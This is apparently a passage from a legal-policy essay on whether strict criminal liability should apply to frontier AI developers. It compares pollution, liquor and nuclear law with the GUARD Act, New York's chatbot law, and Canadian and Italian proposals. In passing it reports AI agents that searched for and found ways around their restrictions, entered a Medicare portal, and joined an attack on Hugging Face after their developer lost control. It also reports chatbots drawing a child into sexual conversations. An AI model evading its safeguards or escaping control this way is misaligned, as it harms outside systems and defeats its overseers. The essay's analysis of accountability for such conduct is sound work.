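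The parallel does not hold for the calculation about the pumps, because an AI agent can look for ways around its safeguards and a pump cannot. OpenAI's agents looked for ways around their restrictions in July and found them. If the same model is trying to get around two safeguards that each work 99 times in 100, they could fail together far more often than once in 10,000. An AI regulator would therefore have less reason than the NRC to trust its numbers, and would have to rely more on judgement.

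A conduct offence needs inspectors, as licensing does, or nobody will discover the missed precaution. This weakens the argument that nuclear law can require wilfulness only because it has licences, and that AI needs strict crimes because it has none. Once a government has inspectors who understand frontier models, it can give them the power to stop a dangerous run, which would prevent more harm than fining the company later. Congress is discussing parts of such a system. Lau and colleagues write that the rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. In the meantime, a strict offence might have some value as a stopgap, mostly for simple precautions that an outsider can check from records.

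### Ordinary harm to children

AI products already do ordinary harm, so the contrast between food that hurts people often and AI that might kill them all at once is incomplete. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) counts at least 75 lawsuits in American courts over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children. One case concerns a 13-year-old girl from Colorado who killed herself in 2023. Chat logs showed that bots made by Character.AI, a company that lets users create and talk to AI characters, had drawn her into sexual conversations. The company settled with her family and others in January 2026.

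Lawsuits are allegations, and it is often hard to prove what led someone to suicide. But harms like these are much closer to the ones that produced the doctrine. They recur, so officials can see whether a new rule reduces them. The product is widely used. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* cites a survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. A lonely 13-year-old is also less able to protect herself than almost any adult customer.

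Illegal liquor sales were the first of Sayre's classes of public welfare offences, and in some states a bar that serves a minor is guilty even if its staff honestly believed he was an adult. A rule that companion chatbots must keep out children could work the same way. Investigators could pose as 14-year-olds to see which companies let them in, as they already do with bars.

The GUARD Act, formally the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026*, would ban AI companions for anyone under 18 and make companies check users' ages. It would also create two crimes. A company would commit the first by making a chatbot publicly available "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact that" it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or carry out violence. Each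 would carry a fine of up to $250,000 per offence and no prison.

The bill sets modest penalties and regulates a product sold to millions, with a vulnerable public to protect, yet its crimes still require a guilty mind. Its rules on checking ages, which most resemble the liquor laws, instead carry civil penalties, also up to $250,000 per violation, and the bill does not mention fault for these. The Atomic Energy Act makes the same division, even though it deals with the opposite kind of harm.

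The sponsors also began with a broader crime. The version introduced in the U.S. Congress in October 2025 covered anyone who designed, developed or offered a chatbot that "poses a risk of" soliciting minors for sexual conduct, so the risk alone would have been enough for a conviction if the company knew of it or recklessly disregarded it. The Senate Judiciary Committee narrowed the offence before approving the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, as Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) describes. The crime now depends on what the chatbot does with minors. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May, according to the U.S. Congress record, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses pass it before then.

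The sponsors may have kept the fault requirement because they think the companies are at fault. In a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Senator Richard Blumenthal accused AI companies of "looking away" while their products caused sexual abuse and suicide. If he is right, "reckless disregard" would apply to many of these companies, and removing the requirement would mainly expose those that had been paying attention.

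Constitutional protection of speech is another reason for caution. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books they had not read. Justice Brennan accepted that the law could make food distributors "the strictest censors of their merchandise", but reasoned that a bookseller under the same pressure would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. A chatbot company facing conviction for any forbidden sentence might likewise block much harmless conversation, including advice that a troubled teenager needs. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In the *Garcia* case against Character.AI, the judge declined to decide at an early stage that it did. An offence of failing to check users' ages would raise less of this problem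 than an offence based on what the chatbot said, although adults may also object to proving their age before they can use a chatbot.

States have gone further than Congress on chatbots, again mostly through civil law. New York's governor signed a law in October 2026 that bans "unsafe" chatbot features for children. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) explains that a feature is unsafe if, at any point in a conversation, it makes the chatbot do things such as claim to be human, flatter the user or encourage secrecy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation from January 2027, El Cronista reports. The law is strict, but it isn't always clear. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit group, told Associated Press (*New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026) that it leaves open "where ordinary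 conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A court can decide what counts as flattery in a civil case, but it would be harsh to convict a company of a crime for guessing wrong.

The rationale therefore fits a narrow rule about children's access to chatbots better than it fits any crime of causing a catastrophe. But such a rule would have little to do with building frontier models. Character.AI became notorious for its companions, not for the capability of its models. The GUARD Act would apply to anyone who offers a chatbot to the public, but not to a developer's unreleased research prototype, however dangerous it might be.

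## Which duties of a frontier developer the rationale covers

A frontier developer could break the law by filing a form late or by causing a disaster, and few people would want the same rule about fault for both. Courts never used the four premises to justify strict liability for everything a company does. Dotterweich was guilty of shipping mislabelled drugs without knowing of the shipments, but nobody suggested that if a customer had died, he would have been guilty of homicide without being at fault.

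Legislators could impose at least five duties on developers, and the table shows how each fares against the premises. The premise about a chosen trade has two columns because it contains two claims, one about fair notice and one about the ability to comply.

| Duty | A lapse can affect many people | They cannot protect themselves | A modest penalty is suitable | The developer has fair notice | Reasonable care ensures compliance | Verdict |
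|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register and report incidents | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the law defines an incident | Yes, once the developer finds the incident | Covered |
| Submit to an audit | Indirectly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if auditors are available | Covered |
| Test before release | Yes | Partly | Partly | For named tests | For named tests | Partly covered |
| Contain agents during internal use | Partly | Yes | Partly | For named precautions | For named precautions | Partly covered |
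| Avoid large-scale harm | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not covered |

Whether the rationale covers a duty depends most on companies' ability to comply with it, because strict liability is unfair only to companies that break a rule despite taking care. Suppose careful companies account for 5 of every 100 missed filing deadlines and 50 of every 100 escapes by AI agents. Without a fault requirement, 5 blameless companies could be convicted in the first case and 50 in the second. These figures are invented, but taking care does prevent missed deadlines more reliably than it prevents escapes.

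### Reports and audits

The rationale most easily covers the duty to register. A company knows how much computing power it has used and can look up the deadline, so if it fails to register, somebody has almost certainly been careless. A small fine is enough punishment, and hardly anyone would think of the company as a criminal.

Incident reports matter more to outsiders, who often have no other way to learn of a break-in. One report can also protect many people. For example, if a developer finds that a contractor's test environment has an unintended internet connection, a prompt report can warn every other developer that uses the contractor.

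The deadline has to run from discovery, though, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. OpenAI learnt only in August that an agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal in June, so it could not have met a deadline of 72 hours from the intrusion. If the deadline ran from discovery, prosecutors would have to prove that someone at the company knew of the intrusion, but not that anyone knew the law required a report or decided to hide the intrusion. The court in *International Minerals* similarly distinguished knowing the facts from knowing the law. Strict liability would mainly catch companies in which one team found an incident and the team that files reports never heard about it. Deliberate concealment deserves a heavier penalty, and prosecutors could prove knowledge in such a case.

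The law also has to say clearly what counts as an incident. Slabe cites a Lawfare analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI statutes arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face attack. If specialists are unsure whether the best-known incident of the year had to be reported, it would be unfair to convict a company for guessing wrong. A duty to report any unauthorised entry into an outside system would be much clearer.

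Strict liability for failing to report an incident works better if the incident itself is not a strict liability crime. Suppose each offence carries a $200,000 fine, and a company that hides a model's escape has a 20 per cent chance of being caught. If the escape is a crime regardless of fault, a company that reports it can expect to pay $200,000, while a company that hides it risks two fines but has an expected cost of only $80,000. If only the failure to report is a crime, reporting brings no fine and hiding the escape has an expected cost of $40,000. A legislature that wants reports therefore has a reason not to punish careful companies for the incidents they report.

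A duty to submit to an audit fits the rationale for similar reasons. The public can't inspect a developer's records, but the developer can hand them over. The offence would be refusing access, supplying incomplete records or missing the deadline. A bad result would not be an offence, because a careful company might receive one. Auditors may be scarce at first. A company that needs an audit before releasing a model can wait for one, but a company with an annual deadline may be unable to comply and should have a defence like the one in *Park*.

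Slabe accepts strict liability for a developer that misses a reporting deadline or ships a model without a required audit. He describes this as a matter for regulatory rather than criminal law, so a civil penalty might satisfy him. Strict liability would also add little in the most obvious cases, since a company that locks out an auditor usually does so deliberately.

### Tests and containment

Testing before release and containing agents each involve a duty to take a precaution that the law names and a duty to prevent a bad result. The rationale supports strict liability only for the first duty, because it is the only one a developer can reliably fulfil.

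Even for named tests, a modest fine won't deter a company that expects to gain far more by skipping one. Skipping a test for that reason is deliberate, so the law could punish it heavily and still require fault. The premise that the public is helpless is also weaker for testing than for containment, because users can often decline the product, although a bad release can affect more people.

Krook goes further and argues for strict liability offences when developers create agents that cause systemic risks, meaning harms that spread through whole societies, economies or infrastructures. He regards these harms as wrongs against the state as a whole because they are cumulative and irreversible. A chemical manufacturer can be strictly liable if its chemicals get into rivers or the air, and he suggests treating agents that escape their developer's control similarly. He expects strict liability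 to make developers more vigilant.

The English case *Alphacell v. Woodward* (1972) illustrates the comparison. A paper manufacturer kept polluted water in tanks beside a river. Brambles and ferns clogged the pumps meant to stop the tanks from overflowing, and the water ran into the river. The company was convicted and fined £20. The House of Lords upheld the conviction even though prosecutors had not proved that the company knew of the overflow or had been careless.

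The manufacturer knew what was in its tanks, and unclogging a pump required no new science. A developer with a misconfigured network is in much the same position. The situation is different when a developer's agent finds a flaw that no engineer knew about, because an agent can search for a way out, unlike polluted water.

Krook acknowledges that people can still get around models' safeguards after more than twenty years of research on such attacks, and that researchers may already be doing what strict liability would push them to do. He also says that developers could be responsible for failing to put proper safeguards in place. If prosecutors had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, they would be proving something very like negligence.

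English pollution law considers fault at sentencing, though not at conviction. For a large company that causes the most serious category of harm, the sentencing guideline for environmental offences sets a starting fine of £1 million if the company acted deliberately and £50,000 if it bore little or no blame. A containment offence could work the same way, with a small fine for every missed precaution and a much larger one where prosecutors proved fault to the jury.

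### Proving fault in cases of serious harm

The rationale does not cover an offence of causing large-scale harm, because the penalty would be too severe and developers could not be sure of complying. *Morissette* also counts against covering it. It is harder to say how the law could convict a careless company when no individual in it knew enough to be guilty.

Slabe proposes a crime of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a British offence of failing to prevent fraud that took effect in September 2025. A large organisation commits the British offence if someone acting for it commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. In the AI version, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The defendant could then avoid conviction by proving it had taken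 reasonable precautions.

He describes this as a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, and puts the burden on the company because the company has the evidence. That argument is strong after the intrusions of 2026, when developers held nearly all the records. He also thinks that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the message a conviction is meant to send.

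The reversed burden matters most when a jury can't tell whether the company was careful. Suppose that, after hearing the experts, the jurors think there is a 40 per cent chance that the precautions were reasonable. In an ordinary negligence trial they would have to acquit, because a 60 per cent chance of carelessness is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. Under a reversed burden, they would have to convict. While safety methods remain unsettled, many cases may be this uncertain, so courts would convict some careful companies, though far fewer than under an offence with no defence.

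This compromise has a precedent in *Wholesale Travel*, where the offence carried up to five years in prison. The rationale for public welfare offences only partly supports the compromise. The developer has better access to the evidence, which justifies making it explain what it did, but a heavy penalty is still a reason to make the prosecution prove fault.

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would instead treat the AI's conduct as the company's own. American law already holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit. According to Slabe, Diamantis would extend this rule to any AI system that a company controls and benefits from. Since most serious crimes require a mental state, courts would infer the company's mental state from patterns of harmful conduct.

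About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack. That is certainly a pattern, but it is stronger evidence about the agents than about the company's precautions. Slabe objects that the proposal ignores those precautions when deciding guilt. It is also unclear whether the proposal would cover the attack, because OpenAI had lost control of the agents and gained nothing from a break-in that spoilt its own test. If courts read "control" and "benefit" broadly enough to cover it, a careful developer could be guilty of serious crimes whenever its agents did something forbidden. Such crimes carry much heavier penalties than the usual public welfare offence, so the rationale would not justify convicting the developer.

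Krook discusses a more promising way to find fault in a company, an Australian approach called systems intentionality, under which a court can work out a corporation's state of mind from its policies and practices. A developer with a poor safety culture and no adequate testing process might be reckless even if none of its managers was. A court could then examine whether OpenAI's procedures made its staff likely to misjudge the June warning, without having to find an executive who understood the danger. If that kind of proof is available, lawmakers have less reason to drop the fault requirement.

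### A person who answers for the AI

Other proposals would make a person responsible. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, consider "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be criminal for a human but no identifiable person is criminally at fault. They reject punishing the AI, partly because that would require giving machines some form of legal personality. They suggest naming a "Responsible Person" for each system, who could be a human or a company.

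One version would make developers or users register this person in advance. It could then be a crime to operate an AI system without a registered person, much like driving without a licence. Abbott and Sarch see a practical problem in that the register might have to cover every AI system, since even a simple one might cause unexpected harm. They prefer a default rule that would make the manufacturer or supplier responsible for a commercial product. For other systems, the owner would be responsible, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer.

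The problem with registration largely disappears if the law covers only frontier models, since few companies train them and a computing threshold identifies them. Registration would also strengthen the argument from choice, because an executive who signed up as the Responsible Person would have accepted that role more clearly than Park did. But the executive still might not be able to prevent all the model's mistakes.

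Abbott and Sarch consider holding the Responsible Person strictly liable, especially if the only penalty is a fine, but have "serious reservations". They would allow strict liability only as a last resort, for unusually dangerous activities, and they doubt that using AI is one, since AI may soon make driving safer. They would prefer to make it a crime to negligently or recklessly breach new duties to supervise the AI.

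When they wrote in 2019, they knew of no high-profile Hard AI Crime. The intrusions of 2026 come closer, but some may not qualify, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings and a court might trace the attack to human carelessness. Running agents that can hack, with their safeguards switched off, is also much more dangerous than using AI to steer a car. The exception for unusually dangerous activities might therefore cover containment even if it does not cover AI in general.

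In *The Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime*, Buell (2017) explains why it is hard to blame executives for what happens in large companies. He imagines Clara, who runs a car company and orders her staff to design a car that costs at most $15,000 and weighs at most 1,500 pounds. They meet her targets by fitting a cheap fuel tank, which explodes in collisions and kills 500 people. Clara never knew about the tank. She may be to blame for the pressure she created, but every car involves some risk of death, so it is hard to say when demanding a cheap one becomes a crime.

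An AI executive who insists on an early release date could be in the same position. The engineers might save time by weakening a test, and she might never hear about it. Buell thinks the head of a large company cannot do all the work of obeying the law herself, so her duty is to delegate it properly. If she has done that, convicting her for a subordinate's failure punishes someone who is not at fault. He thinks the responsible corporate officer doctrine may be tolerable within its present limits, which include minor penalties and a defence of powerlessness, but he opposes extending it to serious crimes.

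This is a strong objection to convicting executives when a model causes a disaster, because nobody can say precisely how much risk an AI company should take. It is weaker for narrow duties, such as reporting a known intrusion within 72 hours. Anyone can tell whether the company made the report, and the company can give one executive the job and the authority to make sure this happens. The objection also concerns individuals rather than companies. Buell thinks that convicting a company for a crime that its structure and culture produced can usefully show its managers what they should not do. But he doubts that prosecutors will seek serious convictions against very large companies, because the consequences could put them out of business. Prosecutors usually negotiate settlements instead, which is another reason not to build the law around one very severe offence.

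### Objections in any industry

Paul Larkin, a lawyer at the Heritage Foundation, objects to much of strict criminal liability, regardless of industry. In *Strict Liability Offenses, Incarceration, and the Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause*, he argues that it brands blameless people as criminals, may punish them for conduct they had no reason to think was forbidden, and can't deter people who don't know they are breaking the law. He objects mainly to prison, and wants courts to hold that jailing someone for a strict liability offence is unconstitutional. He accepts small fines, which he compares to taxes or user fees.

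His objection about notice has little force when applied to a frontier developer. He worries about people who don't know that their rubbish counts as hazardous waste, but a company that spends billions of dollars on computing power can pay staff to find out which rules apply to it.

Larkin fairly sets out his opponents' familiar answer to the objection about deterrence. The threat of strict liability can make a company check its work more carefully before it breaks a rule, or persuade it to stay out of the business. This answer works only if checking would reveal the problem, as it would with an open network connection.

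His comparison with taxes is harder for supporters of an AI offence to answer. If a fine carries no more blame than a tax, it is unclear why the state needs a criminal conviction to collect it. In a paper for the Heritage Foundation, Larkin suggests that legislators often choose criminal penalties because the police are already on the payroll and can serve as inspectors. Milk laws used criminal enforcement for much the same reason. But an ordinary police officer cannot inspect a training cluster. A government would have to hire specialists, and it could let their agency impose civil fines. Police and prosecutors would still be useful when a company lied or destroyed records, but those crimes normally require intent.

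President Trump took up similar concerns in an executive order of 9 May 2025, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations". The order calls strict liability offences "generally disfavored" and directs federal agencies to consider civil or administrative enforcement instead. Agencies must list the crimes their regulations create and the mental state each requires. If an agency proposes a new regulatory crime without a fault requirement, the White House must review it as a significant rule.

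The order covers crimes that depend on federal regulations, so it would matter if Congress let an agency decide what developers had to report and made it a crime to break the agency's rules. It does not bind the states or stop Congress from writing a strict offence into a statute. It also has a national security exception, which officials might apply to some AI rules.

One part of the order supports the argument from choice. When agencies decide whether to refer a violation for prosecution, they are to consider whether the suspect had specialised knowledge or held a licence in the industry. Frontier developers have the knowledge. But agencies are also to consider how aware the suspect was that the conduct was unlawful, so expertise does not replace evidence about what the developer knew.

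### Canada and Italy

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have divided an AI developer's duties by fault. The government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had the parliamentary session ended.

The first group of offences covered failures to carry out regulatory duties. A company responsible for a "high-impact" AI system would have had to assess and reduce the system's risks, monitor whether the precautions worked, keep records, publish a description of the system, and notify the minister if its use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Prosecutors would not have had to prove fault, but a company could have avoided conviction by proving due diligence. The maximum fine for a company was C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

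The second group included the crime of making available an AI system whose use causes serious physical or psychological harm, or substantial damage to someone's property. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew such harm was likely or was reckless about it. A company could be fined C$25 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, and an individual could go to prison for almost five years.

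The bill therefore drew the line between regulatory duties and serious harm roughly where the premises suggest. But it was more lenient than a strict liability offence for paperwork, because a company that missed a notification could plead due diligence. It was also harsher, because a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, the same share as in the EU's AI Act, is hardly modest. A due diligence defence makes such a large fine easier to justify, because a company that can prove it was careful pays nothing.

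The bill might not have covered much of what happened in 2026. It defined harm as injury or loss to individuals, so a break-in at a company such as Hugging Face might not have counted. The serious crime also required making the system available for use, which a developer running a private prototype might not have done.

Article 24 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gave the government twelve months from 10 October 2025 to issue decrees. It told the government to create one or more offences of failing to adopt or update security measures for producing AI systems, putting them into circulation and using them professionally. These offences do not exist in Italian law until a decree creates them.

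The article allows punishment only for intent or negligence, which rules out strict liability. The omission must also create a concrete danger to life, public or individual safety, or state security, but nobody has to be hurt. Because the offences cover production, they could apply before release. The government must set out how responsibility depends on the control a person actually had over the system.

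These conditions protect careful developers better than the Canadian bill would have, but they make prosecution harder. A developer that negligently left a test environment connected to the internet would commit no crime under this formula unless prosecutors proved a concrete danger, which might be difficult even if an agent escaped and copied some company data. Under the rationale for public welfare offences, a legislature could punish that missed precaution with a small fine, without proof of negligence or a concrete danger.
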